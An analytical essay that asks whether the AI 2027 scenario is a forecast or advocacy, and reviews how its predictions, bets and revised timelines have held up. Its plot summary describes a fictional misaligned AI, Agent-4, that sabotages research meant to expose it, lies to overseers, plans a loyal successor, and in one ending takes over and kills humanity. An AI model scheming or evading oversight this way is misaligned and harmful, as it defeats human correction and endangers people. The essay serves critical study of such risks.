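# Is AI 2027 a forecast or a piece of advocacy?

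## What AI 2027 is and what its authors said it was for

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story about the near future of artificial intelligence, with dates and figures. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published it online on 3 April 2025 with five named authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, worked on governance at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, until he broke with the company in 2024. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen had founded an AI safety advocacy organisation, Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard, and Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, rewrote the others' drafts to make them livelier.

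In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) claim that superhuman AI will change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did, and they offer the story as their "best guess" at how. Some readers think it is closer to campaigning. Introducing her interview with Kokotajlo in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Jasmine Sun reports that some critics think the authors used their credentials to make doom seem inevitable, and that another thinks forecasts in general mix evidence with advocacy.

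### The story

AI 2027 opens in mid-2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks on their own. They look impressive in demonstrations but often fail in use. By the end of that year OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is building the world's largest datacenters and training its models mainly to speed up AI research, so that each model helps make the next. In early 2026 Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster. China responds by pooling its AI companies around a fictional champion, DeepCent, and in early 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model). Soon afterwards OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, faster and more cheaply. An intelligence explosion follows, in which AI systems do the AI research and their capabilities grow very fast.

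By September 2027 in the scenario, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are working at about 50 times human speed and making a year of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that training has given it goals its makers did not intend. It sabotages some of the research that might expose it and plans to build a successor loyal to itself. Researchers find suggestive evidence of the misalignment, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent two months behind.

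The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which wins the trust of the government and the public. American and Chinese AIs then arrange a sham peace that leaves a single AI in charge, and in 2030 that AI kills humanity with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. Outside researchers join the company, catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down. OpenBrain rebuilds from models whose reasoning people can read in English, takes over its American rivals' computing power with the government's help, and builds a superintelligence (an AI far beyond the best humans in every field) that obeys the few people who run it. Alexander, summarising this good outcome for his own readers, called it "technofeudalism".

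### How they wrote it

In August 2021 Kokotajlo published a similar scenario, a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like", which described the near future of AI year by year. Its good record is much of the reason people paid attention to AI 2027. He told Sun that the earlier post took him perhaps two months at half-time. AI 2027 took five people more than half a year, working roughly full-time.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the period after that, and so on until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again. On the website they describe doing this once, but in the preface to the PDF edition they write "many times". The draft that became the published text dates from December 2024.

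*AI 2027* says its authors were not trying to reach any particular ending. That is true of the race ending, which they wrote first. The slowdown ending did have a target, a future in which humans stay in control, and they went back to the branching point to look for the most likely route there. The AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* to the story adds that this was harder because they were steering towards a good outcome from "a rather difficult situation". So the race ending is their guess at what happens, while the slowdown ending is roughly their guess at how things would go if they turned out well. Writing the endings this way doesn't make them equally likely.

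When the drafts reached 2027, the team would stop and run war games. In these tabletop exercises, eight to fourteen people spend four hours playing companies, governments and AI systems. The exercises start in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staffers and journalists. AI 2027 gives the number of exercises behind the scenario as about 25. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives "more than a dozen" in one place and over 30 in another.

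Kokotajlo's favourite example of what the games taught him is the lie detector. In one game, the players had their AIs build a working polygraph. Two governments that distrusted each other could then check a treaty by questioning each other's leaders every day. A president could test his own people for loyalty, and the results set off a coup and a countercoup. The team considered turning one of the games directly into the scenario, but decided to write it from scratch and borrow ideas from them. The lie detector appears in a footnote to the slowdown ending, where the authors doubt that China would trust one built by American AIs.

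The exercises lend some support to the later, political part of the story but none to its dates, because every game begins with the superhuman coder already in existence. The games also ended in very different ways. In some the AI followed human intentions, in others it did not, and a few escalated to a third world war. That range of outcomes is a reason to think that a great deal could happen after April 2027, but it does not single out the path the authors chose to write down.

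Comments from outsiders were the other main input. The largest round came at the end of December 2024, when more than 100 people commented on the draft. The authors say dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work gave feedback. The acknowledgements include Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of bold claims for AI, alongside many people who work on AI safety. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent AI researchers, said "Nobody has a crystal ball" when he recommended the finished work.

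Five research supplements support the narrative. The timelines supplement estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive, and the takeoff supplement estimates how fast AI will progress after that. The compute supplement covers how many chips each company and country will have. The security supplement deals mainly with how well a company like OpenBrain could protect its models from theft, and the goals supplement with the goals that AI systems might end up with. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, supplied independent forecasts on timelines, takeoff and revenue.

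AI 2027 has no separate supplement on politics. When Sun asked about this, Kokotajlo said that the team had put the question to think-tank staff, congressional staffers and AI policy people in Washington, that nobody knew, and that "We just picked the best guess and ran with that." An early draft had SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, becoming law. The bill failed, and the published version has almost no meaningful regulation. This affects how much confidence the plot deserves, because its turning point is a 6–4 vote by a joint committee of company and government officials, and that vote rests on the authors' judgement. They write that up to 2026 they were mostly extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. But for 2027 they think that AI might improve as much as five times slower or faster than they depict.

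### What they said it was for

The AI Futures Project team writes on the opening page of the website that AI 2027 is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." In footnote 4, the team says that people sometimes mix prediction and recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. "We emphatically are not doing this", they write, and they hope that what they depict never happens.

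The denial is emphatic, but it covers only one motive, wanting the story to come true. Nothing in footnote 4 rules out a second motive, publishing a frightening prediction so that people will act to prevent it. A little further down the same page, the authors say that they hope to start a broad conversation "about where we're headed and how to steer toward positive futures". They omit the sentence about predictive accuracy from the PDF preface, where they write that society is "nowhere near prepared" for superintelligence, that very few people have tried to describe a plausible path through it, and that they wrote AI 2027 to fill the gap. The reminders that the scenario is not a recommendation are in that edition's appendices.

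AI 2027 tells a detailed story partly because detail makes the writer think, though a probability and a date would have been much safer. Kokotajlo gave Sun an example from his 2021 post. Going year by year, he had to ask what would happen once everybody was talking to chatbots and began to question them about their feelings. He guessed that companies would train the chatbots to recite a dull party line, which customers would dislike. Writing a private scenario at OpenAI led him to think that companies that fall behind in the race will suddenly become interested in safety rules, since the rules would now bind the leader.

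The other part is accountability. The authors complain that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague". They committed themselves to particulars, and invited critics to do the same by offering bets and prizes for rival scenarios, because they wanted to make it possible to settle years later who had been right. They admit that the task is impossible in a sense. They compare it to predicting the course of a third world war in 2027, but note that the American military still finds it useful to game out a war over Taiwan. From October 2027 in the story onwards, they are guessing at the strategy of systems smarter than themselves, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. They guessed anyway because they thought the exercise would have lost much of its value if they had stopped at the abstract claim that a superior intelligence would find some way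 to win.

The authors use "best guess" to mean the single most likely year (the mode), not the year by which the chance that the event has happened passes one half (the median). If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 17% and 2029 14%, and spreads the remaining 49% thinly over later years, her mode is 2027 but her median is 2029. The authors were in roughly this position. Alexander explained in the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working, and that other members of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. They kept the story in 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because "it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one that moves faster than about four in five of the futures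 they had in mind.

Most of the team expected the story to run too fast. That sits a little awkwardly with a goal of predictive accuracy, and a sceptic could fairly ask why people who cared only about accuracy would publish it. There is a decent innocent explanation. A mode is a legitimate thing to depict, and the team disclosed the gap between the story's pace and their own expectations on the first day, in a footnote and in Alexander's post. In November 2025 they added a note on the front page "to prevent misunderstandings". They also didn't claim that the whole sequence was probable. Kokotajlo told Sun that the chance of this exact scenario happening is "extremely small", since every added detail lowers it.

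### Forecast, scenario, recommendation, advocacy

People who argue about AI 2027 use words like "forecast" and "scenario" loosely. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, definite enough that it can turn out wrong. For example, AI 2027 predicted that coding agents would score 85% in mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software problems. A scenario is a connected story of events, which its writer may or may not think likely. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a scenario that changes a premise of AI 2027 by giving OpenBrain two strong rivals only a month behind it. AI 2027 is both a scenario and a forecast, a dated story that its authors present as their best guess and want readers to compare with events.

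AI 2027 makes at least one recommendation. In an appendix, the authors write that slowing down is a better choice than racing, though they decline to endorse many of the other decisions in either branch. Their later scenario, Plan A, from July 2026, is explicitly labelled a recommendation. Advocacy is work meant to move readers towards a belief or action that its authors favour. Kokotajlo did this when he left OpenAI and called for more transparency from the leading AI companies, as did Larsen when he founded the Center for AI Policy.

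To say that AI 2027 "functions as advocacy" can then mean three different things, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

One claim is that the authors set out to persuade. Their explicit statements count against this, as does Kokotajlo's account to Sun, in which he says that the story "wasn't written with any particular lesson in mind". Alexander's launch post supports the claim, since he hoped the scenario would make the team's timeline of three to five years "feel plausible" or at least get people arguing about specifics. The authors' backgrounds offer some support too. In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a columnist recalled Kokotajlo telling him in 2024 that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. The columnist also noted that Kokotajlo and Lifland have ties to effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has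 warned about AI for years. This biographical evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who sincerely puts the risk at 70% would write a story that ends in catastrophe whether he was campaigning or simply reporting what he expects.

The claim can also be about how the text is written. It then depends on whether the text has the features of persuasive writing, such as a gripping plot or a fork where one vote leads to extinction and the other to prosperity, and the authors' motives hardly matter. A sincere forecaster can write such a text without meaning to. Kokotajlo partly grants this. He says his scenarios were not meant to entertain anyone or to prove that everyone is going to die, but adds, "Now, they do have those effects."

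Calling AI 2027 advocacy can also mean that it led readers to change their minds or plans. Forecasts often do this. When meteorologists predict that a hurricane will hit a town and the residents leave, the forecast has moved people to act, but nobody would call it a campaign for that reason. Equally, a pressure group's leaflet is advocacy by intention even if its projection is accurate and no one reads it. AI 2027 could likewise be a forecast in its authors' minds and advocacy in its form or results, so showing that it alarmed people does not show that anyone wrote it to alarm them.

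A wrong date in AI 2027 is mainly evidence about its authors' skill. It would begin to count against their motives only if the errors kept making their case seem more urgent. Alexander lists three misses in Kokotajlo's 2021 post. Kokotajlo expected American chip restrictions on China in mid-2024 and AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI-written propaganda that had not materialised. Misses in both directions are about what honest guessing looks like.

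## Whether the predictions can be checked, and how they have scored

*AI 2027* makes dated predictions that can be proved wrong, unlike a warning that disaster is coming "soon". It has coding agents scoring 85% on a named test in mid-2025 and a superhuman coder at work by March 2027. The AI 2027 team rest much of their defence on the fact that such predictions can be checked. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland granted that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks specific hypotheses are worth making anyway.

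This defence only covers claims definite enough to be proved wrong, and the team set themselves a loose overall standard. When Kokotajlo and Lifland launched the story on the Effective Altruism Forum, they called the team "highly uncertain" and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality". It is hard to say when a story has failed to do that, so the claims worth checking are the ones with a number and a date.

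### What they predicted and what happened

AI 2027's most precise predictions are for mid-2025. It predicted that coding agents would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 72%, and that agents that operate a computer would reach 65% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) report in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the best SWE-bench score at the deadline was 74.5%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. That was a gain of 2.5 points, compared with the 13 predicted. The best score at the end of the year was still only 81%.

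Many other forecasters made the same mistake. Respondents to an AI Digest survey guessed 88% for the end of 2025. They also guessed only about half of the leading AI companies' real combined revenue, while AI 2027's estimate was close and slightly low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers the survey, but the comparison isn't wholly independent because the AI Futures Project helped write the article.

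| Prediction in AI 2027 | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified | mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that by October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at $18 billion | 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading US company 3–9 months ahead of the others | late 2025 | 0–2 months, on the authors' estimate |
| China pools its AI projects | mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
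| Revenue of $55 billion, valuation of $2.5 trillion | 2026 | Revenue ahead of schedule, according to the team |
| AI makes software research 1.9 times faster | end of 2026 | Disputed |
| 4% of Americans name AI as the most important problem | 2027 | Not yet due |

The last row refers to a regular Gallup poll question. Philip, host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, thought the team had underestimated how unhappy the public would be about AIs that can hack on their own. Kokotajlo and colleagues stood by the 4%. They argued that companies would keep the scariest capabilities secret and that the poll is hard to move, since only 1% had named climate change the previous month. So far, 4% looks more likely to be too high than too low. In August 2026 the team called public salience their biggest predictive error, because the survey they track had shown no progress. They added that AI does seem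 much more salient than a year earlier and wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure.

The authors also graded the prose, sentence by sentence. They had predicted that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants, that few people would use them, and that coding agents would quietly start to change programmers' work. They marked all of this as correct or nearly so. They gave themselves little credit for the passage on how companies train models to follow a written specification, which was already true in April 2025 and which they called an easy prediction.

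Some of the prose is too vague to grade. AI 2027 says companies update their models "frequently", and a reader who commented on the grading gave this a B or B minus because the authors had never specified how often. AI 2027 also predicted that 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The authors list this as a potential counterexample but left the question open. A footnote had limited the prediction to behaviour that users did not provoke, and Grok's was partly provoked.

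Two of the misses concern the plot rather than its speed. In the story, one American company pulls ahead, and in mid-2026 China concentrates its computing power in a single national effort. In reality, the American companies are nearly level, and the team concede that they would probably have heard by now if the Chinese government had consolidated its AI projects. Max Harms, who mostly liked the scenario, objected to both plot points within weeks of publication, and the evidence so far supports him. The scenario came closer on the gap between the two countries, putting Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones. The team measured a gap of about four months using a composite of benchmarks.

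### Bets and bounties

On the AI 2027 website, the AI Futures Project also offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind about a forecast enough that they would have written a substantially different scenario, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. The team asked people who disagreed with a forecast to bet against them.

The AI 2027 team had confirmed two bets by the time it reviewed the first reactions. In one, Diego Basch bet that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Each side staked $100, and the judge is Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel. An even bet makes sense for the team only if it thinks the chance of reaching the milestone by then is above one half. That fits Kokotajlo, whose median for the intelligence explosion was then 2028, but not Lifland, whose median for the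 superhuman coder was 2030.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post, "What 2026 Looks Like". The judges, who will look at the record as of April 2028, will be drawn from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth and the three best AI systems of the day. If AI 2027 is at least as accurate as the older post, Kulveit pays $800. Otherwise he receives $100. The AI 2027 team therefore needs only about an 11% chance of winning (100 divided by 900) to break even. Even so, the teammate who wrote up the bet disagreed with Kokotajlo about taking it and complained that they were "basically giving money away to Jan". Taken at face value, this means the teammate put the chance of AI 2027 matching the older post below one in nine. The older post set a high but not impossible standard. Astral Codex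 Ten had said it read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years after it appeared.

These are small sums, and $100 is too little to give anyone much reason to be honest. The bets are more useful as a record, since each has a date, a judge and a definition that the team can't quietly change later. Most of the offers the team received amounted to betting on whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, and they could only make that bet a limited number of times. They wanted conditional bets, of the kind "if there's an intelligence explosion in 2027 - 2028, X will happen". Such bets would test the later chapters, but neither of the confirmed ones does.

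A writer called Yitzi answered the request for rival scenarios with a story in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion until the next decade. The team's reply explains why they expected events to move more slowly than in their own story. If three such shocks are independent and each has a 30% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A writer who always picks the most likely next step leaves out all three, because each is unlikely on its own, so the story tends to run too fast.

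### The authors' own grade

Lifland and Kokotajlo published their grading on 12 February 2026. Their method is to write a detailed trajectory, wait, and then check whether events are roughly on track or "veering off in a different direction entirely". If events are on track, they estimate how fast those events are moving relative to the story and adjust the forecast by the same factor. They express the speed as a multiplier, where 1 means that events are keeping pace with AI 2027 and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast.

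OpenAI's valuation gives a rough example. It was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. The scenario has the leading company reaching $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI was at that figure in October, six months after publication, so its valuation rose at about a third of the predicted pace. The comparison is rough because a private company's valuation jumps whenever it raises money, and because moving the start date by a few weeks would change the result noticeably.

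The combined result for the numerical predictions was about 65%, though it depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category and then across categories, so that computing power would not dominate the result. This gave between 58% and 66%. Their reason is sensible, since their uncertainty is about how capable an AI a given amount of computing power will produce. Their method also gave a lower figure than the 84% that campaigners could have reported and defended to make the scenario look vindicated.

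They then used the ratio to adjust the story's dates. In AI 2027, the climb from full coding automation to superintelligence takes all of 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by the ratio, 0.65, gives about 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029, the dates they reported. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for that moved the window to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

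A first-year pace of 65% is too slow for the story's dates but close to what Kokotajlo, its lead author, gave as his own forecast on publication day. The story has its superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication, and his median for the intelligence explosion was about a year later than the story's. If that extra year comes from uniformly slower progress, it implies a pace of 23/35, or 66%.

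By July 2026 they had added a note that the pace was "more like 75%". In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which metrics are used and how they are averaged. But they had also changed the list of predictions. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmarks, which included the bad SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 items on computing power, most of which had scored well. They also split the estimate of AI's effect on research speed into one for public models and one for internal models. They disclosed these changes, and dropping old predictions is reasonable for estimating the current pace. Still, the rise from 65% to 75% probably reflects the changed list as well as faster progress.

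Grading the forecast requires judgement about which version of the prediction to use. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. On METR's measure at 80% reliability, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the AI 2027 team's April 2025 model that reaches the superhuman coder in March 2027. It was only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the team's published graph, because that curve contained an error. Holding the team to what it published means using the lower figure.

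The other item is uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up an AI company's software research, and it was far behind schedule. A randomised trial of early-2025 tools by METR found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. The team did not know this when they wrote AI 2027, and they later lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. They estimated that uplift in late 2025 had only reached the level they had originally assigned to the start of the year. Replying to a comment, the AI Futures Project (2026) argued that there had been real progress during 2025 and that the low mark was "arguably" unfair. The mark does understate the growth in uplift, but it is fair for the level, which is what AI 2027 had predicted.

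A pace ratio treats every shortfall as a delay. If SWE-bench scores rise more slowly than they do in the story, the multiplier goes down and superintelligence arrives a little later, but it still arrives. Only the check for "veering off" could show that the story itself is wrong, and the authors give no rule for deciding when events have veered off. The 65% also leaves out differences from the plot, such as a close American race and a China that has not woken up.

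### Who else has looked

Both graders helped write the scenario, so outside opinions matter. The earliest check was a forum post, *Checking in on AI-2027*, which concluded that by the end of September 2025 reality had "essentially realized" every prediction timed for August, about a month late. Losing one month in five means progress at 80% of the predicted pace. The post's conclusion is generous on SWE-bench, where the best score had not reached the predicted 85% by December. The post also said that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

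A writer on the blog Second Thoughts read the results more harshly, pointing out that uplift stood at only 17% of what the team had predicted and that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weak direct evidence of what AI can do in the real world. A member of the team replied that the leading companies' revenue had since risen above the story's numbers. Revenue is a fair answer to the complaint about the real world, since customers are paying for something, but it answers the complaint about uplift less well, because the plot depends on AI speeding up AI research and not on sales.

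In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared the AI 2027 scenario with records of how companies use AI internally. He argued that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark, while real work is messy. He found that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than it did in the scenario. He does not think the forecasters are dishonest, and he grants that many of their predictions have been "stunningly accurate". His evidence covers only a few months and leaves out most of Anthropic's work, because Anthropic has not released data of the same quality. That omission matters because the AI 2027 team changed their forecast in November based on evidence from inside Anthropic.

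### How the team's dates moved

The forecasters have revised their dates four times since publication and changed the milestone they were dating. They first replaced the superhuman coder with the automated coder, a slightly easier milestone that an AI company reaches when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November 2026 they switched to the superhuman AI researcher, which a company has when it would rather rely on AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers without AIs.

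| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Turn of 2025–26 | automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| 2 April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| 16 August 2026 | automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

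The team moved its predictions to later dates in a new version of its timelines model on 31 December 2025. In January the Guardian reported this as a leading expert pushing back his estimate of AI doom, and said the team now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. The early 2030s fits Lifland's median for autonomous coding, but Kokotajlo's was late 2029. Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going somewhat more slowly than in AI 2027. On 27 January the AI Futures Project published a clarification subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings".

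The forecast dates moved earlier again in April 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which opens with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", gives several reasons. METR had released a better version of its test, newly tested models had continued the fast trend, and the forecasters now thought the length of task AI can handle was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, not every 5.5. Kokotajlo also cut the task length he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This last change is more a judgement than a measurement, and it moves the date a long way.

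The August change was small. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, another member of the team, added two new ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive, from coding uplift and from company revenue, and made their forecasts conditional on nobody slowing development down. The ranges were very wide. Lifland's ran from June 2027 at the 10th percentile to October 2070 at the 90th, and Halstead's ran from January 2027 to January 2050, with a median of January 2029. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident when all three methods gave him nearly the same answer, but he had guessed the parameters for all three himself. Lifland and colleagues admitted that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing them. They said they had tried to set the parameters before looking at the results, but that Lifland had already seen those of the simplified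 uplift model when he set his.

The largest move followed METR's report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic, where four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks. They estimated that AI progress at the company was running about twice as fast as its historical rate, and they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone (2^0.8 is about 1.74). On that measure, reality was five months ahead of AI 2027.

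All the forecasters now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. This was a large shift for Lifland, whose median in August for the easier milestone, the automated coder, had been January 2030.

The team were candid about how badly their model had done. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November 2026. To get new dates, they extrapolated several trends, which mostly pointed to the second half of 2027 or to mid-2028. They also kept the old model but discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's number, which gave a median of February 2027. This is a legitimate way to use new evidence if the model is basically right, but the model had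 just failed a test, it had rated the remaining futures very unlikely, and the team could not reach strong conclusions about why it had failed. They warned that they had published quickly and that there might be errors in the modelling.

Critics replied within days. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence in METR's report as proprietary, so hardly any outsiders could judge it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He worried that some people were overreacting, and thought many of them were making up for updates they should have made months earlier.

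Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but he grew less comfortable with them over the following weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that METR's report is evidence only about how well AI automates AI research. Many people with longer timelines accept that AI could automate AI research soon. They doubt the next step, from an AI that is superhuman at AI research to one that beats top experts at everything, because the data for other fields may be slow to collect. He also thought that extra computing power for experiments had probably caused some of the acceleration.

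The team's willingness to move its dates in both directions counts in its favour. A campaign that depended on alarm would have had no reason to publish later dates in December 2025, when the obvious headline was that the doom forecasters had backed down. A good forecaster's revisions should also be unpredictable, because anyone who knows which way their next update will go should make it now. Kokotajlo's median moved later, then earlier twice, and in November the team moved its dates earlier again. Three moves in the same direction within a year could be chance, or they could mean that the team reacted too slowly to the evidence, which is roughly Mowshowitz's complaint.

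But the test is weaker than it looks. Every median in the table falls between 2027 and early 2032, and any of those dates would support a case for governments to act now. Changing the dates was somewhat embarrassing for the team but never weakened their argument. It would have been more telling if the evidence had pushed them to 2050 and they had published that. The November post also calls for a pause in frontier AI development a few lines after the new dates. This doesn't make the dates insincere, since people who believed them would want a pause, but readers now get the forecast and the request together.

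### What the scores leave out

AI 2027's predictions about benchmarks, revenue, valuations, computing power, poll results and dates can be scored, but the claims that make it alarming, about misalignment, takeover and extinction, can't be yet.

The success of AI 2027's early predictions is little evidence for its later ones. Up to 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends, and someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is nonsense could have extended the same trends. Suppose a believer and a sceptic both think it 80% likely that coding agents will take off in 2025. When the agents do take off, neither has any reason to move towards the other's view. To tell which of them is right, we need to know whether AI is speeding up AI research by a large factor, since the rest of the scenario follows from that. Uplift was AI 2027's worst category in February, but by November the closely related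 measure of AI-driven progress had become the one measure on which reality was ahead of the scenario. The world may have changed very fast in those nine months. It's also possible that nobody can yet measure this well, as both the redactions and the wide range in METR's own estimate suggest.

The AI Futures Project starts its tabletop exercises in April 2027 because it considers that the last period in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". It thinks that before then governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way and companies are unlikely to become secure enough to keep China out, but that afterwards governments will consider extreme moves. Agent-4, the committee vote and both endings all come later, so even if every prediction up to April 2027 proved correct, the part of the scenario that people argue about would remain untested.

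The predictions about misalignment are the hardest to score. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong commented that the capability predictions were being graded rigorously while the claims about alignment remained "essentially unfalsifiable at the prediction stage", since we can't grade whether a model is aligned until something goes properly wrong. The reader hoped that research on the inner workings of models might eventually provide a measure. The scenario adds to the difficulty because its dangerous AI behaves well in front of the people who check it until researchers find suggestive evidence of misalignment in September 2027. A year of well-behaved AI systems would therefore fit the scenario's race ending about as well as a world in which alignment turned out to be easy.

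## How much the numerical models support the story

The later chapters of AI 2027 can't yet be checked against events, so their main support is the research that the AI Futures Project published with them. It consists of five supplements with graphs, probability intervals and, for the timelines, simulation code. Critics say this material makes the story look more rigorous than it is. The timelines supplement is the best place to test this criticism, because in it the team defends the year in the title.

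*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two methods to estimate when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. To meet the definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. Nikola Jurkovic was then at Harvard and a part-time intern at METR.

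### Extending METR's trend

The simpler method starts from METR's measure of the length of tasks an AI can complete with 80% reliability. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. The forecasters then had to guess what task length a superhuman coder must handle and how fast AIs would reach it.

For the first guess, the threshold, Jurkovic chose a month and a half of working time and Lifland chose ten years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but he raised the figure because METR's tasks leave out difficulties of real work, and because the people METR timed were not always experts and didn't know the code. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

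Lifland and Jurkovic used a median estimate of 4.5 months for the task length to double, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. This was a compromise between METR's long-run figure of 7 months and its figure of 3.5 months since 2024, which rested on only a few models. Lifland gave a 45% chance that growth would be exponential, with doublings at a steady pace, a 45% chance that it would be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that doublings would slow down. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

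Making each doubling 10% shorter than the last has a large effect on the total time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6, and *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months in total. That total stays below 45 months however many doublings there are.

| Target | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady pace | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic's threshold, 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
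| Lifland's threshold, 10 years | about 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Tasks of any length at all | infinitely many | never | 45 months |

Counting from March 2025, the steady pace reaches Jurkovic's threshold in December 2028 and Lifland's in April 2031. The superexponential curve reaches them in August 2027 and April 2028. Lifland's threshold is 80 times longer than Jurkovic's, but the superexponential curve reaches it only eight months later because the doublings are very fast by then.

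The forecasters added about four months for the agents to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models in-house than they release. They then shortened the whole period to allow for AI's help with AI research. They did this in the steady case too, so even their "exponential" runs grow faster than exponentially. Both forecasters got a median of 2027 after simulating this many times with values drawn from their intervals.

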